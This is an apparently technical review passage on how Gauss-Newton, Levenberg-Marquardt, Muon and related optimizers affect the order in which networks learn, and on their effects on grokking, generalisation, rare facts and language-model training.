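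These results are weak evidence about Gauss-Newton, because whitening the inputs of a nonlinear network also changes its kernel. In a more direct test, Wadia and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the original images with exact Gauss-Newton and with gradient descent, using the whole training set at every step. On 10,240 images, Gauss-Newton reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth as many steps as gradient descent. In these comparisons, its training loss was lower than gradient descent's, but its test loss was higher.

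One classifier can have a higher test loss than another even when both misclassify the same images, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Damping removed the disadvantage. Wadia and colleagues used the preconditioner

((1 − λ)B + λI)⁻¹,

where B is the Gauss-Newton matrix, so that λ = 0 gives Gauss-Newton and λ = 1 gives gradient descent. Every value below 1 reached its best validation loss in fewer steps than gradient descent, and near λ = 0.5 the test loss was also lower than gradient descent's. At that value the preconditioner is 2(B + I)⁻¹, which is Levenberg-Marquardt with μ = 1. Only directions with curvature well below 1 therefore keep the learning order of gradient descent. Wadia and colleagues infer that gradient descent's preference among the steepest directions was unhelpful on these images. If so, the harm from undamped Gauss-Newton came from the flatter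 directions.

### Exact Gauss-Newton in reversible networks

Wadia and colleagues had to use a small network because the computation for each step grew as the cube of the number of parameters. Buffelli and colleagues avoided this with reversible networks. Each layer splits its activations into two halves, a and b, and updates them in turn:

a ← a + W₁σ(V₁b), then b ← b + W₂σ(V₂a).

Subtracting the same terms in the opposite order recovers the layer's input from its output. Running the network backwards therefore gives the change in each layer's output needed to produce a desired change in the final output. A pseudo-inverse of the hidden activations then converts this into a weight change. Only the matrices W are trainable. The fixed random matrices V expand each half to 8,000 units, enough to make the rows of the Jacobian linearly independent for a batch of 1,024 images.

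Buffelli and colleagues trained networks with 12 million parameters on MNIST and 147 million on CIFAR-10. When they trained on only 1,024 images and used all of them at every step, Gauss-Newton converged much faster than Adam or stochastic gradient descent. Each optimizer used the largest learning rate at which its loss did not diverge.

On the full data sets, in batches of 1,024, Gauss-Newton started fast and then stalled. On CIFAR-10, even stochastic gradient descent eventually overtook it. In a run of 1,000 passes through the data, Gauss-Newton's training loss improved little after the first 50 passes and tended to rise after 150. Wadia and colleagues found a different failure, in which Gauss-Newton fitted the training images well and did worse only on new ones.

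To find the cause, Buffelli and colleagues measured the loss on each batch just before and after the step computed from it. Gauss-Newton reduced that loss by a much larger percentage than the other optimizers did, especially early in training. It was fitting each batch closely in ways that did not help with other batches. The difference lasted for 80 passes, long after the overall loss had stalled. Smaller learning rates and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, did not solve the problem. The same stall appeared on two regression tasks and in networks without the 8,000-unit expansion.

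Buffelli and colleagues also looked for feature learning. They compared internal representations using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. The representations and the tangent kernel barely changed under Gauss-Newton but changed substantially under Adam. The researchers concluded that Gauss-Newton had stayed in the lazy regime and that this could explain its poor generalisation.

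However, the kernel and representations also barely changed under stochastic gradient descent, which reached a lower training loss on CIFAR-10. Laziness may therefore explain why both methods did worse than Adam, but it cannot explain why Gauss-Newton did worse than stochastic gradient descent. Gauss-Newton also moved the weights about as far as Adam did, and much further than stochastic gradient descent did, possibly because it takes long steps in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

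The reversible design made damping hard to test. Levenberg-Marquardt damps the full Jacobian, but Buffelli and colleagues had no efficient way to do this, so they damped the pseudo-inverse of each layer's activations instead. This worked slightly better than their usual cutoff for small singular values, but Gauss-Newton still did worse than Adam.

The update used by Buffelli and colleagues is "exact" in its effect on the batch outputs. Unlike standard Gauss-Newton, it solves for each layer's step separately and divides by the number of layers, so even in the lazy regime it can end at a different function from gradient descent. They acknowledge that the two rules may generalise differently.

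Second, it applies the inverse Jacobian directly to the cross-entropy gradient, without the curvature of the loss that generalised Gauss-Newton includes. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, derive how this affects the gap r between the predicted probabilities p and the labels. Under generalised Gauss-Newton the gap follows dr/dt = −r. Without the loss curvature it follows

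dr/dt = −Fr, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

With two classes, this makes the decay rate 2p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the correct class. The rate is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.02 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. The network therefore corrects confident mistakes slowly, even on a full batch, so learning speeds in these experiments were not fully equal.

### Step size and initial weights

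In their main experiments, which used synthetic data, Arbel and colleagues found that Gauss-Newton can learn useful features from small initial weights, and that its features get worse as the steps get longer. They also ran a check on MNIST. They trained a teacher network with 50 hidden units to classify the digits, then trained a student with 5,000 hidden units to reproduce its output probabilities on 3,000 images. As with the synthetic data, after they refitted the output layer, small Gauss-Newton steps gave good test results and larger steps gave worse ones, while gradient descent improved with larger steps until it became unstable.

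The experiments used very little damping, normally equal to the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the tangent kernel, so the rate λ/(λ + λ_min) was between 0.5 and 1 for every mode. Gauss-Newton can therefore learn useful features even when it has almost no spectral bias.

The activation function also affected which optimizer generalised better. Arbel and colleagues used SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU with an adjustable bend. With small initial weights, Gauss-Newton generalised better when the bend was sharp, and gradient descent generalised better when it was gentle.

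Buffelli and colleagues tried both suggestions from Arbel and colleagues in their own deep networks. Smaller steps did not prevent the stall, and larger initial weights worked better than smaller ones, the opposite of the earlier result. The two sets of experiments differ in depth, task, loss and batch size. Arbel and colleagues computed every step from the full training set, so their networks could not overfit individual batches.

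### Grokking

Some networks reach 100 per cent training accuracy long before they generalise. Their test accuracy stays near chance in the meantime, then rises, often abruptly. Power and colleagues reported this effect in 2022 and called it grokking.

A standard example is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. There are 9,409 possible pairs. A network that trains on half of them can memorise their answers, or it can learn a rule that also works for the other half.

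*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) uses a linear model to show that slow modes alone can delay generalisation. The model has two inputs, and the sign of the first determines the correct class. The second input is irrelevant and has a small variance ε, but its weight starts large. In the training examples, the first input is always large, so this unwanted weight soon stops causing errors. In the test examples, the first input is small relative to the second, so the unwanted weight keeps causing errors until it has shrunk.

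Each step of gradient descent multiplies that weight by about 1 − ηε. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps. Preconditioning with the inverse covariance of the inputs changes the factor to 1 − η, and the same reduction takes 22 steps. Neither feature learning nor weight decay can account for the delay, because a linear model cannot learn features and this one has no weight decay.

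Two explanations from 2024 connect grokking in real networks to spectral bias. Kumar and colleagues proposed that the network first fits the training data in the lazy regime and generalises only once it starts to learn features. Zhou and colleagues proposed that the network first learns low frequencies that are prominent in the training set but do not predict the test data, and generalises once it has learned the higher frequencies.

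*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay to the size of the weights instead. In this account, the solution that memorises has larger weights than the solution that generalises, and regularisation takes time to shrink them. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. If nothing else changed the weights, their squared norm would fall from V_mem to V_post in about

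ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ)

steps. The paper reports 293 runs that support its scaling predictions, and its method for predicting the delay at the moment of memorisation had an average error of 34.6 per cent.

### Levenberg-Marquardt and the delay

Jiang and colleagues reasoned that if slow kernel modes cause grokking, a preconditioned optimizer should shorten the delay before generalisation. They deliberately lengthened this delay by multiplying either the network's output or its initial weights by a factor α, which moves training closer to the lazy regime.

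In one test, a network with 100 hidden units was trained on addition modulo 23, using 90 per cent of the 529 pairs. Under stochastic gradient descent, the delay before generalisation grew with α. Levenberg-Marquardt reduced the delay considerably, and the test curves looked similar for every α. Fitting a polynomial in 100 variables to 450 training points gave the same result.

The polynomial task was the only grokking experiment that included a frequency measurement. It tracked the error at the largest frequency along two lines through the input space, one through a training point and the other in a direction representing unseen data. Stochastic gradient descent reduced the error quickly on the first line and much later on the second, with a delay that depended on α. Levenberg-Marquardt reduced the error on both lines at about the same time. This supports Zhou and colleagues' account, but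 the measurement covers only one frequency on two lines through a 100-dimensional space.

The next test used 1,000 MNIST digits, squared loss and enlarged initial weights. Levenberg-Marquardt again shortened the delay, but its final test accuracy was clearly lower than that of first-order methods. Its loss kept falling while its accuracy no longer noticeably improved. The weights grew, shrank or stayed the same size depending on the optimizer, and grokking occurred in every case, so it does not always require shrinking weights.

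In a variant with cross-entropy and only 200 digits, weight decay did explain the improvement. The training loss reached zero to machine precision when test accuracy was about 55 per cent. After that, only weight decay could change the network, and test accuracy rose to about 75 per cent under every optimizer. Grokking therefore seems to have more than one cause.

Finally, Jiang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, without weight decay. Validation accuracy began to rise sooner under generalised Gauss-Newton than under Adam, but it stalled at about 45 per cent, while Adam reached nearly 100 per cent. Further Gauss-Newton steps did not help, and the validation loss rose slightly.

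### Switching between optimizers

On MNIST, Jiang and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by running Levenberg-Marquardt for 2,000 steps and then AdamW (Adam with weight decay) for 20,000. The final accuracy matched or exceeded that of AdamW alone. They argue that this supports their view that Levenberg-Marquardt stays close to the lazy regime.

But the switch also introduced weight decay, which the paper lists only for AdamW. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay alone would shrink the weights to about 14 per cent of their size over 20,000 steps. That would almost cancel an eightfold enlargement of the initial weights, one of the settings used to induce grokking. Switching to Adam without weight decay would show how much of the recovery came from the change of optimizer.

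The transformer reached full accuracy when training switched from Gauss-Newton to Adam without weight decay after 3,000 steps, so weight decay is not essential for recovery. But Adam needed about as many steps as when it started from scratch, so starting with Gauss-Newton saved no time on this task. The validation loss also spiked during the Adam phase.

Buffelli and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with Gauss-Newton and Adam in both orders, switching after 50 passes through the data. Adam trained without difficulty after Gauss-Newton and reduced the training loss below the level where Gauss-Newton stalls. In the reverse order, Gauss-Newton stalled again, at a slightly lower loss than Gauss-Newton alone but above what Adam reached by continuing. This suggests that laziness isn't the whole problem, since the features Adam had already learned should otherwise have helped much more.

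### Equalising the singular modes instead

Other optimizers shorten grokking without losing accuracy. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob take the gradient matrix of each layer, keep its singular directions and make all its singular values equal. On modular addition and multiplication, networks trained this way reached high test accuracy after a few passes through the data, while those trained with ordinary gradient descent stayed on a long plateau. The method also shortened the delay on sparse parity, where the label depends on the product of a few of the inputs.

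Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, tested Muon, which approximately equalises the singular values of each layer's update. Across seven tasks, mostly modular arithmetic, transformers grokked after an average of 103 passes through the data with Muon, compared with 153 with AdamW.

A network can therefore learn at similar speeds in many directions and still generalise well, at least on tasks with noise-free labels. But these methods equalise singular modes of the gradient, not kernel modes. They also limit the step length in each direction, whereas undamped Gauss-Newton takes whatever step the linear approximation requires to fit the batch.

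### Which explanation fits which result

The experiments differ in batch size and damping as well as in their networks:

| Experiment | Batch | Damping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadia and colleagues, small convolutional network | Full | None | Lower training loss, higher test loss |
| The same network | Full | λ = 0.5 | Lower test loss than gradient descent |
| Buffelli and colleagues, reversible networks | 1,024 | Cutoff or damping within each layer | Training and test loss stall |
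| Arbel and colleagues, one hidden layer | Full | Very small | Useful features with small initial weights and small steps |
| Jiang and colleagues, addition modulo 23 | Full | 0.0025 to 0.07 | Shorter delay |
| Jiang and colleagues, MNIST with squared loss | 200 | Falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 | Shorter delay, lower final accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues, transformer | 512 | Falls from 1 to 0.1 | 45 per cent accuracy, against nearly 100 for Adam |

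The **lost learning order** explanation applies only when the weak modes are mostly noise and training stops early. It fits the small convolutional network, where Wadia and colleagues compared test losses at the step with the best validation loss and found that damping removed the problem. It does not explain the transformer's failure, because the labels in modular addition contain no noise. It also does not explain why the training loss stalled in Buffelli and colleagues' experiments.

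Jiang and colleagues favour lazy training as the explanation for their own results and for those of Wadia and Buffelli. Only Buffelli and colleagues measured the kernel during training, and they found it nearly constant under stochastic gradient descent too. Arbel and colleagues' results show that Gauss-Newton can leave the lazy regime. Laziness may still limit the final accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' MNIST and transformer runs, but they infer this from the accuracy curves, without measuring the kernel.

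Batch overfitting best explains why the training loss stalled in the reversible networks, where the before-and-after measurements support it most directly. It may also have contributed to Jiang and colleagues' results, since they describe poor final accuracy only on the two tasks that used small batches. But those tasks differ from the others in other ways, and Jiang and colleagues did not repeat either one with full batches. Batch overfitting cannot explain the higher test loss of Wadia and colleagues' network, which was trained on every training image at each step.

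Adding damping fixed the small convolutional network, but the transformer run failed even with damping and a line search. The amount of damping may have been wrong. A damping of 0.1 has little effect on modes with much larger eigenvalues, and Jiang and colleagues do not report the transformer's eigenvalues. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) found a line search essential for stable Gauss-Newton training of language models, so step length matters in large networks.

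*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) bounds the error on new data for damped Gauss-Newton steps on small batches. It derives the bound from how much the trained network would change if one training example were different. The bound is tighter when the smallest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix stays large during training. This is consistent with the harm coming from directions of low curvature, but the analysis covers only regression with wide networks that use smooth activations.

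*SASSHA* (2025) offers another explanation for the results of Wadia and colleagues. Second-order methods may end at sharper minima, where the loss rises steeply when the parameters move. In a residual network on CIFAR-100, three approximate second-order optimizers (none of them exact Gauss-Newton) ended at much sharper minima and generalised worse than the paper's own method, which penalises sharpness.

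Later evidence weakens this explanation. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 sharpness tracked the gap between training and test loss when the batch size varied, but not when the optimizer did. In one comparison on a 20-layer residual network, plain stochastic gradient descent had the sharpest minima but the smallest gap. Its largest curvature was about 1,000, against 158 to 202 for the alternatives. Approximate second-order methods do not always generalise worse either. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports results for networks trained with Shampoo on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Shampoo preconditions each layer with two matrices built from past gradients, and every solution it found had a lower test loss than the one gradient descent reaches with very small steps.

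None of these newer studies repeats the reversible-network experiment or the transformer run. The image experiments did not measure the frequencies of the learned functions, so they provide only indirect evidence about spectral bias. Applying Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' image-blending method to classifiers trained with Gauss-Newton and with gradient descent would show whether Gauss-Newton produces higher-frequency functions, and whether the extra frequencies lie between classes or within them.

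## Experiments on matrix optimizers used for language models

Exact Gauss-Newton takes too much computation for routine language-model training, so developers use less demanding optimizers that rescale each weight matrix's update using only its gradients. The best known is Muon, introduced by Jordan and colleagues in 2024. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used it to train its V4 language model. Models trained with Muon learn the strong and weak components of a task at more equal speeds than models trained with gradient descent, and experiments have found both benefits and drawbacks.

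### How Muon rescales a gradient

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix. Its singular value decomposition is

G = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V have perpendicular columns of unit length, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. Each singular value belongs to a singular mode, which pairs a pattern in the layer's inputs (a column of V) with a pattern in its outputs (a column of U).

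Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, so the weights move equally far along every mode. If G has singular values 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first mode as along the second. In practice, Muon applies this replacement to a running sum of gradients, called momentum, and approximates UVᵀ with a few Newton-Schulz iterations, which use matrix multiplications to push the singular values towards 1 without computing the singular value decomposition. Theorists usually study spectral descent, a simpler version that uses the exact UVᵀ and no momentum.

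Muon counts as second-order mainly because of its link to Shampoo. Shampoo adds up GGᵀ and GᵀG over past steps in two matrices, L and R, and steps along L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). If the sums contain only the current gradient, then L = UΣ²Uᵀ and R = VΣ²Vᵀ, and the step becomes

UΣ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ.

Muon without momentum is therefore Shampoo without memory, and Shampoo approximates each layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

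The link to curvature is loose, however. In a single linear layer with squared loss and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the curvature is the same in every direction. Gauss-Newton then removes the same fraction of the error from every mode, and can remove all of it in one full step. Muon instead removes the same amount of error from every mode at each step, so an error of 4 takes four times as many steps as an error of 1.

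Muon's step also stays the same size when the gradient becomes tiny. Dragutinović and colleagues found that spectral descent kept overshooting modes it had already learned, because it turned small leftover errors into full-sized steps. Adding momentum did not stop this.

### Singular modes are not frequencies

The "spectral" in spectral descent refers to the singular values of matrices. A singular mode of a weight matrix need not correspond to any frequency of the function the network computes. A linear network computes a linear function of its input whatever the rank of its weights, so none of its modes oscillates faster than another. In the one-weight network sin(wx), the frequency rises with w while the rank stays at 1.

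No one seems to have directly measured the frequency of the functions that language models learn with these optimizers. This would be difficult because text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so there is no natural path between two inputs along which to count oscillations. Studies instead report losses, accuracies and matrix ranks.

This evidence is therefore relevant to spectral bias only by analogy. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) draws that analogy and suggests that optimizers like Muon partly reduce spectral bias. The analogy is reasonable because in both cases the optimizer changes how long weak components take to learn relative to strong ones.

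### The order of learning in a deep linear network

The clearest theory concerns a network with two linear layers, W₂W₁x, that starts from very small weights. The inputs are again uncorrelated with equal variance. Let s be the strength of one mode in the data, measured as a singular value of the correlation matrix between inputs and targets, and let σ(t) be the strength the network has reached in that mode. Under gradient descent with small steps,

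dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

The factor σ appears because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layer. A mode that is almost absent from both layers grows very slowly, then quickly, and levels off at s. This takes time proportional to 1/s, up to a logarithmic factor, so gradient descent learns the modes one by one, strongest first. Between modes, the network stays near a saddle point, where the loss hardly falls.

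Spectral descent increases each layer's strength in a mode at a constant speed, so the product grows as

σ(t) = min(t², s).

All modes grow together, and each stops when it reaches its target. A mode of strength s takes time proportional to √s, so weaker modes finish first. The table shows two modes, with strengths 4 and 1. For gradient descent, σ starts at 0.001 and a mode counts as "learned" when it reaches 99 per cent of its target.

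| Optimizer | Time to learn s = 4 | Time to learn s = 1 | Progress of the slower mode when the faster one is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.6 | 5.8 | 2 per cent |
| Spectral descent | 2 | 1 | 25 per cent |

The two optimizers measure time in different units, so only times in the same row are comparable.

The delay comes from multiplying two layers that both have to grow, which is a form of feature learning. A fixed kernel cannot explain this ordering of the modes. The inputs vary equally in all directions, so gradient descent on a single linear layer would reduce the errors in both modes by the same fraction at each step.

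Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a simplified transformer with linear attention. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in a sequence. Gradient descent learned the heads one at a time, while spectral descent learned them all together. Their formulas for long sequences, assuming equal initial weights, show how large the difference can be. If the inputs vary eight times as much in one direction as in another, gradient descent takes 64 times as long to learn the weaker direction as the stronger one, while spectral descent takes twice as long.

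### When learning everything at once hurts

Dragutinović and colleagues then tested the full version of Muon on a small convolutional network. They added a bright pixel to every MNIST training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so the network could identify the digit from either the handwriting or the pixel. They tested the network on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

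The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel early, while the one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied on the handwriting for much longer. After training, when the two cues conflicted, the SGD network followed the handwriting more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. A linear classifier could read either cue perfectly from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both cues but weighted them differently.

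With a dim pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, but with a bright pixel, Muon's peak was higher. This fits the linear theory, in which gradient descent learns the stronger cue first. Simplicity bias therefore protects a network from a misleading cue only if that cue is the weaker one. The peak could occur at any point in training, and finding it requires test images without the pixel, which a developer unaware of the misleading cue would not have.

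The second test was a routing task, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. It had seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network had to produce the same four output vectors whichever domains it was connecting. All signals passed through a shared 64 × 64 matrix. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output domains.

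SGD gave the correct outputs for the unseen pairings too, and its shared matrix had a rank of about 4, matching the size of the underlying task. Spectral descent fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly but failed on the unseen ones, and its matrix had a much higher effective rank. Under gradient descent, a solution shared by many pairings grows fastest because it receives gradients from all of them. Spectral descent removes that advantage, so separate solutions for each pairing can grow just as fast.

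In the third experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used a step of −2. The network trained with SGD handled the unseen step almost as well as the step of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD network relied mainly on one attention head, and the Muon network used both heads more equally.

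This result is fragile. SGD also failed on the unseen step when Dragutinović and colleagues made any one of these changes:

- replacing squared loss with cross-entropy;
- adding layer normalisation, which standardises the activations at each position;
- adding the fully connected layers that transformers normally contain;
- lowering the rank of the attention heads from 12 to 8 or 4.

Adam and AdamW also failed the original test, so the drawback is not specific to Muon. Neither weight decay nor introducing the steps gradually helped Muon. AdamW did better when the researchers activated the model's weights gradually, one head at a time, but the result depended heavily on the learning rate. Language models are normally trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW, so the experiment is weak evidence that SGD would generalise better on real text.

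### Rare facts and rare classes

Learning weak components sooner is useful when the task consists of separate facts. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) study a model that receives a subject and a relation, such as France and capital, and must answer Paris. When there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often in the training data than each relation. With S subjects and R relations, gradient descent takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the subject part of the answer as the relation part, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the ratio is about 2 for 64 subjects and 16 relations. After the model has learned the relation part but before it has learned the subject part, it tends to give the right kind of answer for the wrong subject, such as the capital of another country. Spectral descent reduces the ratio to about 1.

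Spectral descent also slows down less than gradient descent as the model becomes accurate. Under cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the predicted probabilities approach the correct answers, so the time gradient descent needs to reach an error rate δ grows roughly as 1/δ. The time spectral descent needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The theory assumes a single layer of linear attention, so Li and colleagues also trained a 35-million-parameter language model on 49,152 facts about 8,192 fictional people. With SGD, the rate at which answers matched the wrong person hardly fell before step 10,000. It fell much sooner with Muon, and AdamW was in between. After step 30,000, all three optimizers had similar accuracy, so Muon's advantage was speed. The test questions used new wording but asked about the same facts.

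Li and colleagues argue that their findings are consistent with those of Dragutinović and colleagues because the tasks favour different kinds of learning. One rule covers every pairing in the routing task, but no rule determines a fictional person's birthplace, so the model has to memorise it. A preference for shared structure only delays this memorisation.

Research on unbalanced data gives similar results. Vasudeva and colleagues found that spectral descent learns the main components of a mixture of classes at equal rates, which early in training improves accuracy averaged over the classes. Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Li and colleagues, found that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam in a simple model of memory.

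The advantage does not extend to every kind of data. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW when training a small language model on Shakespeare, but AdamW did better with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, matched in architecture and training budget. On the language task, a few singular modes came to dominate AdamW's weight matrices but not Muon's. This collapse did not occur on the image task. Equal steps seem to help when a task needs many modes at once, and may be unnecessary or harmful when a few are enough.

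### How small batches restore the order

The theory of spectral descent assumes an exact gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that the noise in small batches brings back some of the strongest-first order. For a two-layer linear network, let θ be the strength the network has reached in one mode and λ its target. If the noise is normally distributed with variance σ²L, where L is the current loss and σ now sets the noise level, then on average

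dθ/dτ = √θ · erf((λ − θ)/√(2σ²L)).

Without noise, spectral descent uses only the sign of the remaining error λ − θ, so large and small errors produce pushes of the same size. With noise, the sign is sometimes wrong, more often for small errors, so the push averaged over batches depends on the size of the error. This average follows the error function, erf, which is nearly proportional to its argument when that is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. An error one tenth the size of the noise gives an average push of 0.08, and an error twice as large gives 0.16.

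When the noise is strong, a change of time scale turns the equation into

dθ/dt = √θ (λ − θ).

Strong modes now grow faster than weak ones, but the separation is mild. For modes of strength 4 and 1 that start near zero, the weak mode has reached 82 per cent of its target by the time the strong one reaches 99 per cent. Under gradient descent, the weak mode had reached only 2 per cent by that point. Adding layers increases the separation. With L layers, √θ becomes θ^(1−1/L), which as L grows approaches the rule for gradient descent in a two-layer network.

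The result also holds for noise with infinite variance, because the sign limits the effect of any single batch. However, it assumes the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of real batches. When Jacobs and Burkholz trained a two-layer factorisation with one example per batch, they saw a clearer one-by-one order than the formula predicts.

Noise can also change which function the network ends up learning. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer diagonal linear network, in which each coefficient is a product of 20 weights, on 40 examples with 100 input coordinates. Only five of the true coefficients were nonzero. They used sign descent, which is equivalent to spectral descent on diagonal matrices. With the full batch, it reached a low training loss but spread the solution over many coefficients and did not recover the true ones. It recovered the five correct coefficients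 when they used one example per batch or added artificial noise to the full gradient.

The approximation in Muon's Newton-Schulz iterations can also affect which solution training reaches. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) proves that for linear classifiers on linearly separable data, Muon with finitely many iterations converges to the same kind of solution as gradient descent. Practical versions of Muon add a small constant to the gradient's norm before dividing the gradient by it. Once the gradient is much smaller than this constant, the iterations multiply all the singular values by about the same factor and no longer bring them to 1, so the step is proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. The proof covers only full-batch training of linear models.

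Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which is high when the singular values of a matrix are similar in size, in a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon. Larger batches gave higher effective ranks and tended to reduce validation accuracy. For the matrix that determines which parts of an image attend to each other, the effective rank rose by about 42 per cent from the smallest batch size to the largest.

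In a language model with 162 million parameters trained on 3.2 billion tokens, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6 per cent, and validation accuracy fell from 40.8 to 40.2 per cent. Raising the learning rate along with the batch size increased the rank by 0.3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Larger batches also meant fewer steps on the same amount of text, so noise may not be the only cause of these changes.

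Small batches do not always restore the benefits of gradient descent. In the routing task, spectral descent failed on the unseen pairings even though each batch had only 14 examples, one for each training pairing.

### Full Gauss-Newton on language models

In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu and colleagues (2025) tested how much these optimizers lose by approximating the curvature. They applied full Gauss-Newton to transformers with 45 million and 150 million parameters, trained on web text. They could not store the Gauss-Newton matrix, so they replaced the model with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic approximation, then used Muon to minimise the result. They used a line search to choose how far to move towards the solution.

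The experiment measured how many steps each optimizer needed to reduce the validation loss to 3.25. The batches were so large that increasing them further would hardly reduce the number of steps. All runs began from a model briefly trained with AdamW.

| Optimizer | Tokens per batch | Steps to reach a loss of 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 |
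| SOAP | 240 million | 292 |
| Muon | 40 million | About 860 |

Full Gauss-Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP and 16 times fewer than Muon. The layerwise version, which ignores interactions between layers, kept most of this advantage but needed shorter steps. Both results fit Karakida and Osawa's theory of very wide networks. Using the exact cross-entropy instead of its quadratic approximation made little difference.

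These step counts are a poor measure of total computation, because each Gauss-Newton step at the largest batch size contained about 1,800 smaller Muon steps on the approximate problem. Abreu and colleagues estimate that their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training, and they present it as a way to find the limits of second-order methods rather than as a practical optimizer.

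The advantage also depended on batch size. When every optimizer trained the larger model on 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW's loss was above 4.4. AdamW needed much smaller batches to reach 3.4 on the same amount of text. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' result that large batches favour Newton's method.

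The language models did not stall as Buffelli and colleagues' image classifiers did when exact Gauss-Newton overfitted each batch. Abreu and colleagues used far larger batches, and the inner Muon steps processed each batch in small portions, using each portion only once, which left little opportunity to overfit. Stopping the inner optimization before it reached the exact solution may also have acted like damping, but the experiments did not test this.

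### Training on each example about once

The image classifiers in earlier experiments were trained on the same images many times, so they could memorise errors in the labels. Developers usually pretrain language models on each piece of text about once. Every batch is therefore new to the model, and the loss on it before the update is an estimate of the loss on unseen text.

Single-pass training weakens the main argument for learning weak components late. Accidental patterns in one batch do not keep recurring, so the model has little chance to memorise them. They still add noise to each step, but larger batches or smaller steps reduce that noise. Weak components that persist across batches, such as rare facts, mostly reflect real patterns. An optimizer that learns them sooner can have a lower loss on new text when the training budget runs out, even if a slower optimizer would eventually catch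 up.

With a constant supply of new text, a model that fits its training data well also predicts new text from the same source well, which a fixed training set does not guarantee. Two such models can still differ on inputs that are rare in that source. The routing task is an extreme case, because spectral descent had fitted all 14 training pairings and more examples of them would not have helped with the other 35. Abreu and colleagues would not have detected such a failure, because they measured validation loss on the same kind of web text they used for training.

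Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller data set. It often repeats examples, which brings back the risk of memorisation. Dragutinović and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-2 models pretrained and fine-tuned with Muon memorised more than those trained with Adam or SGD.

A compromise between Muon and gradient descent may suit fine-tuning better. *Muonᵖ* (2026) uses the update UΣᵖVᵀ, which is Muon at p = 0 and gradient descent at p = 1. At p = ½, singular values of 10 and 0.1 produce steps that differ by a factor of 10, compared with a factor of 100 under gradient descent and equal steps under Muon. Intermediate powers improved fine-tuned models' mathematical reasoning and coding, and the results indicate that the best power differs between pretraining and fine-tuning.
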